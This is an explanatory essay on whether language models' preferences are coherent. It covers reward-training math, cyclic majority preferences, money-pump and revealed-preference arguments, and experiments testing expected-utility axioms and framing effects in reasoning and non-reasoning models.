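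One experiment tested whether the Assistant's preferences show up in text outside its own answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given an unfinished user message that promised one of two tasks depending on a coin toss and stopped at "it came up". In one version, heads led to a question about dice, a task the model tends to choose, and tails led to writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it generally favoured the result that led to the preferred task. Its pretrained version usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

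In expected utility theory, the probability an agent gives an outcome doesn't depend on how much the agent wants it, but here the preference changed the prediction. At the model's probabilities, a bet that pays $1 on tails would cost about 1 cent, although it would be worth 50 cents for a fair coin.

The experiment counts against the view that a post-trained network is purely a predictor, but it doesn't settle which of the other views is right. The network could have preferences of its own, as on the shoggoth view, or the Assistant's traits could leak into other text, which is possible on the operating system view. The network could also have learned to predict stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. Because the unwanted task in the version above is also harmful, a general tendency to avoid harmful text might be enough to explain the result. Repeating the experiment with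 two harmless tasks, one much less appealing than the other, would help distinguish these explanations.

*Fictionalism about Personas* instead asks what it means for a model to take on a persona. Realists think the model really has the persona's beliefs and desires, while simulationists think it simulates the persona. The paper argues that realism cannot explain how training would produce such mental states, and that simulationism raises difficult conceptual questions if taken literally. It defends fictionalism, which treats personas as fictional characters in text the model generates. On this view, researchers should distinguish the model's properties from those of its characters.

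If fictionalism is right, the Assistant's preferences may be incomplete, because a story leaves many facts about its characters open. Nothing in *Hamlet* settles whether Hamlet would prefer soup to salad, so there may be no correct answer. Similarly, nothing in a model's training may settle whether the Assistant prefers one of two similar portfolios. If a prompt demands a single letter, the model has to choose anyway, and its choice may depend on an arbitrary detail such as which portfolio came first. This fits the earlier finding that position matters most when two options are nearly tied, although a character with a complete but noisy ranking would show the same pattern. Letting the model say that it has no preference could help to distinguish these explanations. A character with gaps in its preferences should decline to choose in both orders and keep declining when one portfolio is made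 slightly better, whereas an indifferent character should then choose the better one.

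## Whether reward training and penalties can make choices consistent

A text predictor learns people's mistakes along with everything else they write. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. Developers use reward training to select the answers they want from everything a pretrained model could write. The training changes the odds between answers in a predictable way, so we can work out which inconsistencies it removes.

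### What a reward does to the odds

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three stages. Developers first train the pretrained model on examples of good answers. They then have it write pairs of answers, ask people which one is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these judgements. Finally, they train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For a prompt x, this last stage maximises

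$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y, π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before this stage, and β sets the weight of the penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

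The best possible π multiplies each old probability by exp(r/β) and divides by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof that no other policy does as well as π*. The objective equals β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

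Z(x) cancels when one probability is divided by another, which leaves

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}$$

So the new log-odds are the old log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. Suppose the reward model scores A one point higher than B in two wordings of the same question. The old model's odds of choosing A over B were 1 to 4 in the first wording and 1 to 20 in the second. With β at 0.5, training multiplies both odds by e², or about 7.4. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

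| | Old probability of A | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 20% | 65% | 99.98% |
| Second wording | 5% | 27% | 99.91% |

Reward training doesn't remove the wording effect. The odds of A remain five times as high in the first wording as in the second, whatever the value of β. With β at 0.5, the wording still decides which answer the model favours, but a strong enough reward can make the effect negligible in practice. With β at 0.1, A is almost certain in either wording.

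Even this fails when both answers have the same reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the model then keeps its old odds between the two answers at any β. If raters like two portfolios equally, the model still picks A 20% of the time in one wording and 5% in the other. This may help explain why the order effects in earlier sections were strongest when two options were nearly tied.

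The same arithmetic applies to cycles. In the holiday example, the pretrained model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 2/3, or log-odds of 0.69. Suppose the rewards are 0.2 for A, 0.1 for B and 0 for C. With β at 0.5, the model still picks C over A 57% of the time, so the cycle remains. With β at 0.1, it picks A over C 79% of the time, and the cycle disappears. But the three log-odds around the cycle add up to 2.08 both before and after training, because the reward differences cancel. Luce's rule requires them to add up to zero, so a reward that is strong relative to the penalty can make the choices transitive but cannot make the odds fit a single set of strengths.

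These examples assume that the reward for an option is the same in every prompt, which the reward model's training doesn't guarantee. People compare answers to the same prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt changes neither the predicted judgements nor the best policy. The gap between the scores for A and B can also differ between two wordings of a prompt, so a reward model can score A higher in one and B higher in the other.

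A low β magnifies such errors. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a value at which the model gives effectively one answer. At that value, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by about 22,000. If the reward model scored A higher by 0.01 in one wording and lower by 0.01 in the other, a model that started with even odds would almost certainly give opposite answers to the two wordings.

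Real training can miss the target that the formula describes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that cannot represent the target exactly. When β is low, training tends to concentrate such a model's output on fewer and fewer correct answers, because a network easily learns to repeat one of them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward, and the KL penalty only counteracts that goal's effect. A model that always gives the same answer to a prompt no longer contradicts itself when someone repeats the question, but it can still give incompatible answers to different prompts.

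GX-Chen and colleagues preserve variety by giving extra reward to good answers that had a low probability before training. The same correction could in principle give an answer the same probability under two wordings of a question. In the example with β at 0.5, an extra reward of 0.5 × ln 5, or about 0.8, for A in the second wording would give A a probability of 65% in both. But the developer would first have to recognise that the two prompts are wordings of the same question.

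### Why one score cannot express a cycle

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts the share of people who prefer A to B from the difference between two scores:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, the predicted share of people who prefer A is 73%. The predicted majority always favours the answer with the higher score, and scores can be ordered from lowest to highest, so the predicted majorities for answers to one prompt cannot form a cycle.

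Real majority preferences can form a cycle, as the three groups in the holiday example show. If a developer asks those groups to compare recommendations, the best-fitting scores are equal by symmetry, so the reward model predicts an even split on every comparison. Its loss is 0.693 nats, while a model that predicted each pair separately could reach 0.637. Because the scores are equal, reward training doesn't change the pretrained model's odds between recommendations. If that model had learned this cycle from its training text, it would keep the cycle.

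Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that the problem also arises without the Bradley–Terry formula. They require only that when a majority prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. If there are no ties, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Checking every set of three answers is enough, because any longer cycle includes three answers that form a cycle themselves. For example, suppose majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If a majority also prefers C to A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If a majority prefers A to C, then A, C and D do.

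How often this happens depends on how opinions vary. For three answers, Liu, Long and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings at random, with every split of opinion equally likely, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. They also studied a fixed panel of at least three people who each draw a ranking at random. If every ranking is equally likely, the probability of at least one cycle among n answers is at least

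$$1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. With many answers, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain. The same form of bound holds when some answers are better than others, provided that their strengths stay within fixed limits. In this version, each person fills the ranking from the top, picking each next answer with a probability proportional to its strength.

Liu, Long and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, but their probability bounds support this less than they seem to. When people draw rankings in the way just described, the chance that a person ranks A above B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a reward model could describe the whole population perfectly. The cycles appear only by chance, in the majorities of a finite panel. Real raters also agree about many answers,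 such as those with obvious errors, which should make cycles rarer than under random rankings. In the example with three groups, however, the cycle exists in the population itself, so more raters would not remove it.

One alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a network to predict the winner of each pair directly and has two language models compete to write the preferred answer. With all three holidays on the menu, the best strategy is to recommend each a third of the time. With only A and B on the menu, the best strategy is to always recommend A, since two thirds of people prefer it. For the same reason, the model recommends B over C and C over A. Its choices form a cycle because they represent the group's opinions better than a single score does. They also violate regularity, because adding C to the menu raises the probability of B from zero to a third. When a group's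 preferences are cyclic, a developer cannot make the model's choices both faithful to those preferences and consistent.

### The argument from exploitation

Some writers on AI expect capable agents to become consistent for a different reason, which doesn't depend on what raters prefer. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Paying the dean $60 to end up with the same contract is an example. The argument then runs:

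1. Theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless its choices maximise expected utility for some utility function.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Such agents will therefore behave as if they maximised expected utility.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the preferences that a utility function can represent, but it doesn't mention losses. Dutch book theorems concern losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money pump arguments don't establish the premise either, since Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity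 and independence all assume completeness.

Completeness therefore matters a great deal. Suppose an agent owns a furnished flat and can't rank it against a sailing boat. It can't rank the boat against the same flat without furniture either, although it prefers the flat furnished. A trader offers the boat in exchange for the furnished flat, then the unfurnished flat in exchange for the boat. If the agent accepts both offers, it loses its furniture and gets nothing in return.

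However, the agent's preferences do not force it to accept. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule keeps the boat after giving up the furnished flat. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, the rule never makes it act against a preference, because it would not have moved to the second offer if everything available there were worse than what it could have kept. The agent can therefore avoid the loss while its preferences remain incomplete, which means that no utility function represents them.

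One critic replied that the objection concerns how people summarise theorems more than the theorems themselves. Every theorem has premises, and short summaries leave some of them out. The critic offered a small theorem about an agent that can name a price for switching between any two situations. If no circular series of switches makes the agent pay a positive total, its preferences contain no cycle like the professor's. The critic acknowledged that the theorem assumes complete preferences, since the agent has a price for every switch. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles and doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility. Both agreed that completeness needs a separate defence. They disagreed more about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake than about the mathematics.

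A second dispute is about what would follow from the conclusion. As discussed earlier, some utility function fits any behaviour. Rohin Shah has argued from this that maximising expected utility implies nothing about how an AI system will act. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answers that inconsistency can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades for $2 to a version with morning classes, and then saves $1 by accepting a discount for evenings only. The user now pays $1 a week more than for the original membership and gains nothing, because the evening-only deal excludes the morning classes. Some utility function ranks this sequence first, but if the assistant wants a good membership and more money for its user, and weighs the two differently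 each time, it has a reason to start weighing them consistently.

Grace describes three ways such pressure could act. An agent could correct its own preferences, its designers or the selection process that produces it could favour consistency, or consistent agents could outcompete inconsistent ones. She doesn't claim the pressure is strong. People still violate the independence axiom in Allais's example after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

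### Whether language-model training applies this pressure

Pretraining doesn't make a model's choices consistent, because its loss never compares answers to different prompts. Reward training usually doesn't either, because it scores each answer or conversation separately and adds up the scores. A model that picks A over B in one conversation, B over C in the next, and C over A in a third can get the maximum reward in all three. It would lose money only if someone carried its answers from one conversation to another, and losing money this way wouldn't lower its reward.

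Training pushes a model towards consistent choices when one reward covers a whole series of decisions. Suppose developers train a model to run a simulated shop and reward it for the money left at the end. Selling a lamp for $20 and buying it back for $25 lowers the reward, so training should discourage it. But this reward only favours consistent choices about money within one run, not consistent answers to moral questions or consistency between runs. A model could also learn to avoid such losses with a rule like Thornley's, without forming a preference between every pair of options. The rule requires a record of the options already turned down. The model has that record within a conversation, because earlier offers are in the prompt, but not across conversations.

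Rewards for accuracy can improve consistency indirectly, because accurate answers about the same facts must agree with each other. *Revealed Rationality* cites an experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts made a model's forecasts more consistent with each other, although the training did not target consistency. This doesn't work for preferences, because no outcome makes a taste for low risk correct. Developers who want consistent preferences have to reward consistency directly.

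### Penalties that vanish when an answer set makes sense

*Revealed Rationality* proposes a way to do this based on representation theorems, which state that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some probabilities, some utility function or both would explain it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is one, but it concerns preferences between all possible lotteries. Andrews uses theorems that apply to a finite list of answers, so a developer can generate artificial questions, collect a model's responses and calculate a penalty without knowing any correct answers.

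For probabilities, the theorem is Bruno de Finetti's coherence theorem, which is separate from his theorem on exchangeable sequences. A finite set of stated probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if some probability distribution agrees with all of them. The penalty is the bookmaker's guaranteed profit per dollar staked, which Andrews and Sarkar measured in their tests.

For preferences, the theorem comes from the economist Sydney Afriat, and the questions give the model a budget to spend. Suppose a model shops for apples and bread twice, with $12 each time.

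| | Apple | Loaf | Basket chosen | Cost | Cost of the other trip's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 5 loaves | $12 | $9 |
| Second trip | $2 | $1 | 5 apples, 2 loaves | $12 | $9 |

On the first trip, the model could have bought the second basket and had $3 left for more food. If it prefers more food to less, it must rank the first basket above the second. By the same reasoning, its choice on the second trip means it must rank the second basket above the first, so no utility function that rises with the amount of food explains both choices.

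These choices violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. One basket is revealed preferred to another if the model chose it when it could have afforded the other, or if a chain of such choices leads from the first to the second. The axiom requires that if one basket is revealed preferred to a second, the model never chose the second when the first cost less. Afriat proved that a finite set of choices satisfies the axiom if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that rises with every good makes each chosen basket the best one the model could afford.

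*Revealed Rationality* turns this into a penalty using Afriat's efficiency index. Suppose a basket counts as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the model spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradiction disappears. In the example it is 9/12, or 0.75, so the penalty is 0.25. Here the penalty equals the profit a trader could make from the model, as a share of sales. The trader could buy each basket for $9 at one trip's prices and sell it to the model for $12 at the other's, making $6 on sales of $24.

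The index can miss a contradiction when a basket chosen on one trip would have cost exactly the whole budget on another. If the second basket had cost $12 at the first trip's prices, any e below 1 would remove that comparison, and the penalty would be zero even though the choices contradict each other. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the test draws prices independently from continuous distributions, the model always spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on that question's prices and budget. Under these conditions, the penalty is zero if and only if a utility function explains the choices.

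A model can pass both tests and still fail to combine its beliefs with its preferences. Suppose it buys tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. When rain tickets cost 60 cents and dry tickets 30 cents, it buys 10 for rain and 5 for dry weather. When both cost 50 cents, it buys 8 for rain and 12 for dry weather. These choices satisfy Afriat's condition, but they imply contradictory beliefs if the model is risk-averse. The first implies that it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, because otherwise it would not buy more of the ticket that costs twice as much. The second implies that it thinks rain is no more likely than dry weather. A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito gives the exact condition under which one set of probabilities and one concave utility function explain all the choices. The corresponding penalty measures how much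 the larger holdings would have to shrink to remove the contradiction, which is by a third in this example.

### What the penalties could change

Unlike an ordinary reward, these penalties depend on several answers at once, so they can act on the differences between prompts that reward training leaves in place. For the two wordings with old odds of 1 to 4 and 1 to 20, a reward gap of 1 and β at 0.5, A has a probability of 65% and 27% without the penalty. If a very strong penalty forced the model to answer both in the same way, the best compromise would average the old log-odds before adding the reward, giving A a probability of 45% in both wordings. Andrews recommends describing each problem in several ways and counting contradictions between the descriptions as violations. He also recommends keeping the model in one role during each set of questions, because a cautious adviser and a gambler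 need not agree.

The paper reports no training run with these penalties, so their effect on a language model is unknown. The closest evidence is from Buchanan and Foster, who used a similar penalty to make a model's odds between portfolios more stable but tested it only on the same kind of menu.

If a model's answers satisfy the relevant condition, no further test of those answers can reveal an inconsistency of that kind, but this doesn't guarantee that its other answers will be consistent. A model could be consistent about groceries and inconsistent about medical treatment, and the answer to one new question can contradict earlier answers that were consistent with each other. Passing is also weaker evidence when the questions are easy. Andrews cites a 2023 test in which GPT-3.5 had an average efficiency index above 0.997, better than people in similar experiments, but the test used only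 two goods at a time and relatively few budgets, which leave less room for contradictions than larger problems would.

The conditions also don't test whether a model's aims or beliefs are good. A model that spends every budget on apples passes Afriat's test, because its choices maximise the number of apples. A model that gives each of four ranges for a share price a probability of 25%, whatever the evidence, is coherent. Training on the penalties alone could therefore teach a model to ignore the question. For this reason, Andrews proposes adding the penalties to other training signals. Developers would also have to decide which standard to enforce. The condition for expected utility penalises an agent that avoids bets with unknown probabilities, although some people consider such caution sensible.

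### Making the choice outside the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and write a program that queries it. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow, 2025) presents two such programs for a car's voice assistant. The assistant has to decide which object matters most in a given situation, such as an umbrella when it is raining at the destination. Both programs query the model about every pair of objects in both orders and treat contradictory answers as a tie.

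The first program, Pairwise-Score, gives an object one point for every other object it beats and half a point for every tie. It picks whichever object on a menu has the most points. The second, Pairwise-SCC, draws an arrow from each object to every object that it beats or ties with. If following the arrows leads from one object to another and back again, it treats the two as equally good. In the holiday example, both programs would rank the three holidays equally. Their final choices are complete and transitive because both programs sort the objects into a ranking with ties.

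Karnysheva and colleagues compared the programs with simpler methods on 40 objects in 23 situations, using models from 2023. They wrote down the preferences of a model user and measured two things. The first was the share of the user's strict preferences that the method kept. The second was a distance that adds 1 for each reversed pair and 0.5 for each pair that only the method or only the user treats as a tie. The results for GPT-4 were:

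| Method | Situations with valid answers | Strict preferences kept | Distance from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-Score | 23 | 85% | 241.5 |
| Pairwise-SCC | 23 | 14% | 170.7 |
| Raw pairwise answers | 21 | 80% | – |
| A separate rating for each object | 23 | 67% | 191.6 |
| One ranking of the whole list | 7 | 94% | – |

Pairwise-Score kept slightly more of the user's preferences than the raw answers did, so forcing the answers into a ranking did not make them less faithful here. The gain was much larger with Llama 2, the weakest of the three models, from 21% to 68%. The researchers reported results from the best prompt for each method, which probably inflates all of the figures.

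Pairwise-SCC has the lowest distance, but mainly because it treats many objects as equal. Treating all of them as equal would be perfectly consistent but would not help the driver. A single loop of contradictory answers can merge many objects into one group, and GPT-4's 40 objects ended up in about two groups on average, compared with between three and four for the user. With Llama 2, the program put almost everything into a single group and still had a distance of 176.9, nearly as good as GPT-4's.

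The programs also need many calls to the model. Comparing 40 objects in both orders takes 1,560 questions for each situation. And Pairwise-Score is consistent only while the full list of objects stays the same. Suppose the model prefers A to B when it compares them directly. If those are the only two objects, the program picks A. If the developer adds C and D, and B beats both while both beat A, then B has two points and A has one. The program now picks B from a menu of just A and B, although the model's answer about that pair hasn't changed.

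## What written reasoning before the answer changes

A separate program can impose consistency on a model's answers, but a model can also write out steps before it makes a choice. These steps become part of the text from which it predicts its answer. Developers now train many models, called reasoning models, to do this at length before they reply.

### One choice in two wordings

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked language models two questions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had asked people in 1979. In the gain wording, a person receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the loss wording, the person receives $2,000 and then chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the certain $500 in the gain wording and the gamble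 in the loss wording. But both wordings offer a choice between a certain total of $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Someone who cares only about the total and prefers one of these options should choose it both times.

A model that answers with one token reads about gains in one prompt and losses in the other, so its logits can differ. If it reasons first, it may write out the totals, and its answer then follows the same summary in both cases. With r as the reasoning, the probability of answer a to prompt x is

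$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

The wording makes no difference if both prompts lead to each possible summary equally often and the answer depends only on the summary. Neither condition is guaranteed. The model samples its reasoning, so it may work out the totals on one run and write only about avoiding a loss on the next. The original prompt also remains in the model's input, so the word "losing" can still affect the final token.

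Suppose a model without reasoning takes the certain sum 80% of the time in the gain wording and 30% of the time in the loss wording. With reasoning, it works out the totals in 60% of its answers to the loss wording, and in those answers it takes the certain sum 80% of the time, as in the gain wording. It therefore takes the certain sum in 60% of all its answers to the loss wording (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%), and the gap between the wordings falls from 50 percentage points to 20.

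Both options are worth $1,500 on average, so even after the model works out the totals, its choice depends on its attitude to risk. If the certain total were $1,450, a model that maximised expected value would gamble under both wordings, while a cautious one could still take the certain sum under both, and either policy would be consistent.

### Testing the four axioms with and without reasoning

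Tak and colleagues tested all four expected utility axioms with short questions that a model could answer with A, B or "Indifferent". They used open-weight models: Qwen3 in two sizes, with reasoning switched on or off; the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 7B; and Llama 3.1 in two sizes.

| Axiom | Example | What counted as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, asked in both orders | The model declined to compare them, or its answer changed with the order |
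| Transitivity | Three pairwise questions about telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth and letting someone die, and staying silent and letting someone die | The answers formed a cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a chance of $30 and otherwise $10, with the chance rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 | The model switched between the options more than once |
| Independence | $30 or $20, then a 67% chance of each, with $10 otherwise | The preference reversed when the $10 came in |

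Across model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. Tak and colleagues found that the models without reasoning often failed even basic requirements, and concluded that using such models in economic settings has no sound basis. The researchers always took the most probable token, so sampling noise doesn't explain the failures.

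However, passing these tests is easier than satisfying the axioms. The continuity and independence prompts included an instruction to maximise monetary gain, so they mostly tested whether the model could compare expected values, and written calculation should help with that. The independence example doesn't require a calculation, because one option pays $30 where the other pays $20 and both pay $10 otherwise, so the first is never worse. Allais's example is a harder test because the choice is between a certain sum and a slightly larger but riskier one.

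A model could also pass the completeness and transitivity tests by answering "Indifferent" every time. In one published example, Qwen3-8B gave this answer when asked whether it preferred $20 or $30. In its reasoning, it wrote that $30 is more, then considered whether an AI can receive money at all, and went back and forth until it settled on indifference. When the choice was between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, the same model calculated that $100 would grow to only about $100.05 by the next day at a realistic interest rate. That was enough to favor the $105, but the model went on to write that it couldn't choose without knowing the interest rate, and again answered "Indifferent".

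### Weighting probabilities

A second set of questions gives better evidence about independence because the prompts didn't tell the model what to maximise. People often behave as if they gave small chances too much weight and large chances too little. Tak and colleagues measured this with a standard formula for the weight that an agent gives to a probability p:

$$w(p)=\exp\!\big[-\beta(-\ln p)^{\alpha}\big]$$

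If α and β are both 1, the weight equals the probability, as in expected utility theory. If α is 0.65 and β is 1, a 10% chance counts as 18% and a 90% chance as 79%. An agent with these weights that values every dollar equally prefers a certain $50 to an 80% chance of $70, because it values the gamble at only $48. It also prefers a 20% chance of $70, which it values at $17.90, to a 25% chance of $50, which it values at $14.50. This pattern is the common-ratio effect, which violates the independence axiom.

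With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B's choices implied weights close to the stated probabilities and an almost equal value for each additional dollar. It switched sharply from the certain sum to the gamble once the gamble was worth more on average. Without reasoning, models' choices often barely responded to the difference in expected value. The main set of gambles used chances of 30% to 70%, so the result is weaker evidence about chances close to certainty, on which Allais's example depends.

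### Ambiguity, ownership and mood

Reasoning didn't remove every departure from the theory. One question offered $30 for drawing a red ball from either of two 50-ball urns, one with 25 red and 25 black balls and the other with red and black balls in an unspecified ratio. Qwen3-4B strongly favoured the urn with the known ratio even with reasoning, and most of the models chose it nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. Olmo 3 7B Instruct mostly chose by the order of the options, which made it seem indifferent between the urns.

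Avoiding unknown probabilities in this way is called ambiguity aversion. It doesn't violate the four axioms, because they cover only lotteries with known probabilities. It can violate subjective expected utility theory, which also requires an agent to have coherent probabilities for all events. Let q be the agent's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. An agent that strictly prefers the known urn when red wins must have a q below 1/2. If it also strictly prefers the known urn when black wins, its probability of black must be below 1/2 too. That would put q above 1/2, so no value of q fits both choices.

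The question that Tak and colleagues describe pays only on red, so a model that chooses the known urn may believe that the unknown urn contains more black balls than red. That belief would be odd, since nothing in the prompt favours either colour, but it would not be incoherent. Asking the same model to bet on black would show whether its choices conflict with the theory.

The models were more clearly inconsistent about prices. People usually demand more to sell an object they own than they would pay to buy it, which economists call the endowment effect. The models did the opposite. For everyday items such as a mug or a notebook, Qwen3-4B would on average sell for $5.17 but pay up to $7.89. The endowment effect only prevents some trades, but the reverse pattern makes the model a money pump, because at those average prices a trader could repeatedly buy an item from it and sell it back for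 a $2.72 profit.

Tak and colleagues tested whether the model took "selling" to mean getting rid of something unwanted. The average selling price was $4.13 when they described the item as a gift that someone else wanted to buy, and $3.84 when they said the model wanted to get rid of it. Both were still well below the buying price. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to name a price that is fair to the other person instead of the lowest they would accept. Reasoning about money over time was also unreliable. Qwen3-4B required less compensation for longer delays, while Qwen3-8B required more, as expected.

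Emotional prompts shifted the choices much further. When a prompt told Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds, and milder wording made little difference. A prompt to act angry made it gamble even when the certain sum was worth more. Inducing emotions by adding a vector to the model's internal states had smaller effects, and the choices still responded to the payoffs. Both methods slightly lowered compliance with the axioms.

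In one moral question, Qwen3-4B had to choose between saving one life for certain and a gamble with a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The gamble saves more lives whatever happens. When prompted to act afraid, the model correctly calculated that the gamble would save 3.5 lives on average, but it chose to save one, reasoning that a frightened person would want certainty. When prompted to act angry, it did the same calculation and chose the gamble. A correct calculation in the reasoning therefore doesn't ensure that the answer follows from it. The two answers need not contradict each other, though, because the model was following instructions to play a character.

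### Beliefs and preferences

Bini and colleagues separated questions about beliefs from questions about preferences. They put sixteen classic psychology questions to twelve models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and collected 100 answers to each question. They classed an answer as rational if it fitted expected utility and Bayes' rule, and as human-like if it matched the most common human mistake. The table shows results for the four largest recent models.

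| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers | Belief questions with mostly rational answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

As models advanced, their answers became more often correct on the belief questions but more human-like on the preference questions. The older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four.

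Two financial tasks gave a similar result. In one, models saw a series of past values and forecast the next ones. Like people, the smaller models expected high or low values to last longer than they did, while the larger models were more accurate. In the other, models saw a chart of a share's price and decided how much to invest. The larger models' investments depended more on how visually striking the chart was, which also influences people.

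This split arises partly because calculation can settle only some of the questions. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. By Bayes' rule, someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease, however the problem is worded. No such calculation determines how much risk to accept. The reasoning models in the study by Tak and colleagues tended to maximise expected money, which is consistent but may not be what the user wants.

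The two kinds of question overlap, though. Kahneman and Tversky's pair counts as a preference question, but working out the totals is enough to show that the two wordings describe the same choice, so a human-like answer there is partly a failure to calculate. The scoring also favours one attitude to risk. Bini and colleagues counted only the certain sum in both wordings as rational and put a model that gambled both times under "other", although someone who enjoyed risk could do so and still maximise expected utility.

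The study suggests that training on human feedback made the larger models' preferences more human-like and that more data and computing power improved their beliefs, but it didn't test either explanation. The classic questions may also appear in the training text, along with the answers most people gave. None of the twelve models was a reasoning model, so the study doesn't show what long reasoning would do to these answers. Telling the models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility made their answers only modestly more rational.

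### Newer models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 models, some of them reasoning models, between gambles. The study varied the order of the options and whether the same outcomes were described as gains or losses, and 360 people answered the same questions. The models fell into two groups. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected money. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5.

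Order and the gain or loss wording had almost no effect on the reasoning models. Both strongly affected the other models, and the wording influenced those models more than it influenced people. This supports the idea that reasoning turns different prompts into the same calculation. But the study used only three basic pairs of gambles and did not test the four axioms.

The results also changed when a prompt listed 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stating the probabilities, so that a model had to estimate the probabilities before comparing the gambles. All the leading models moved away from maximising expected money, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 slightly and the models without reasoning dramatically.

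Asking an ordinary model to explain itself does not have the same effect as training it to reason. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to maximising expected money, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of that gain. They did not separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it, which can't influence the choice. Comparisons between related open-weight models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning makes the main difference. In Olmo 3, the difference seemed to arise when developers trained the model on example answers, with no systematic effect from later preference and reward training.

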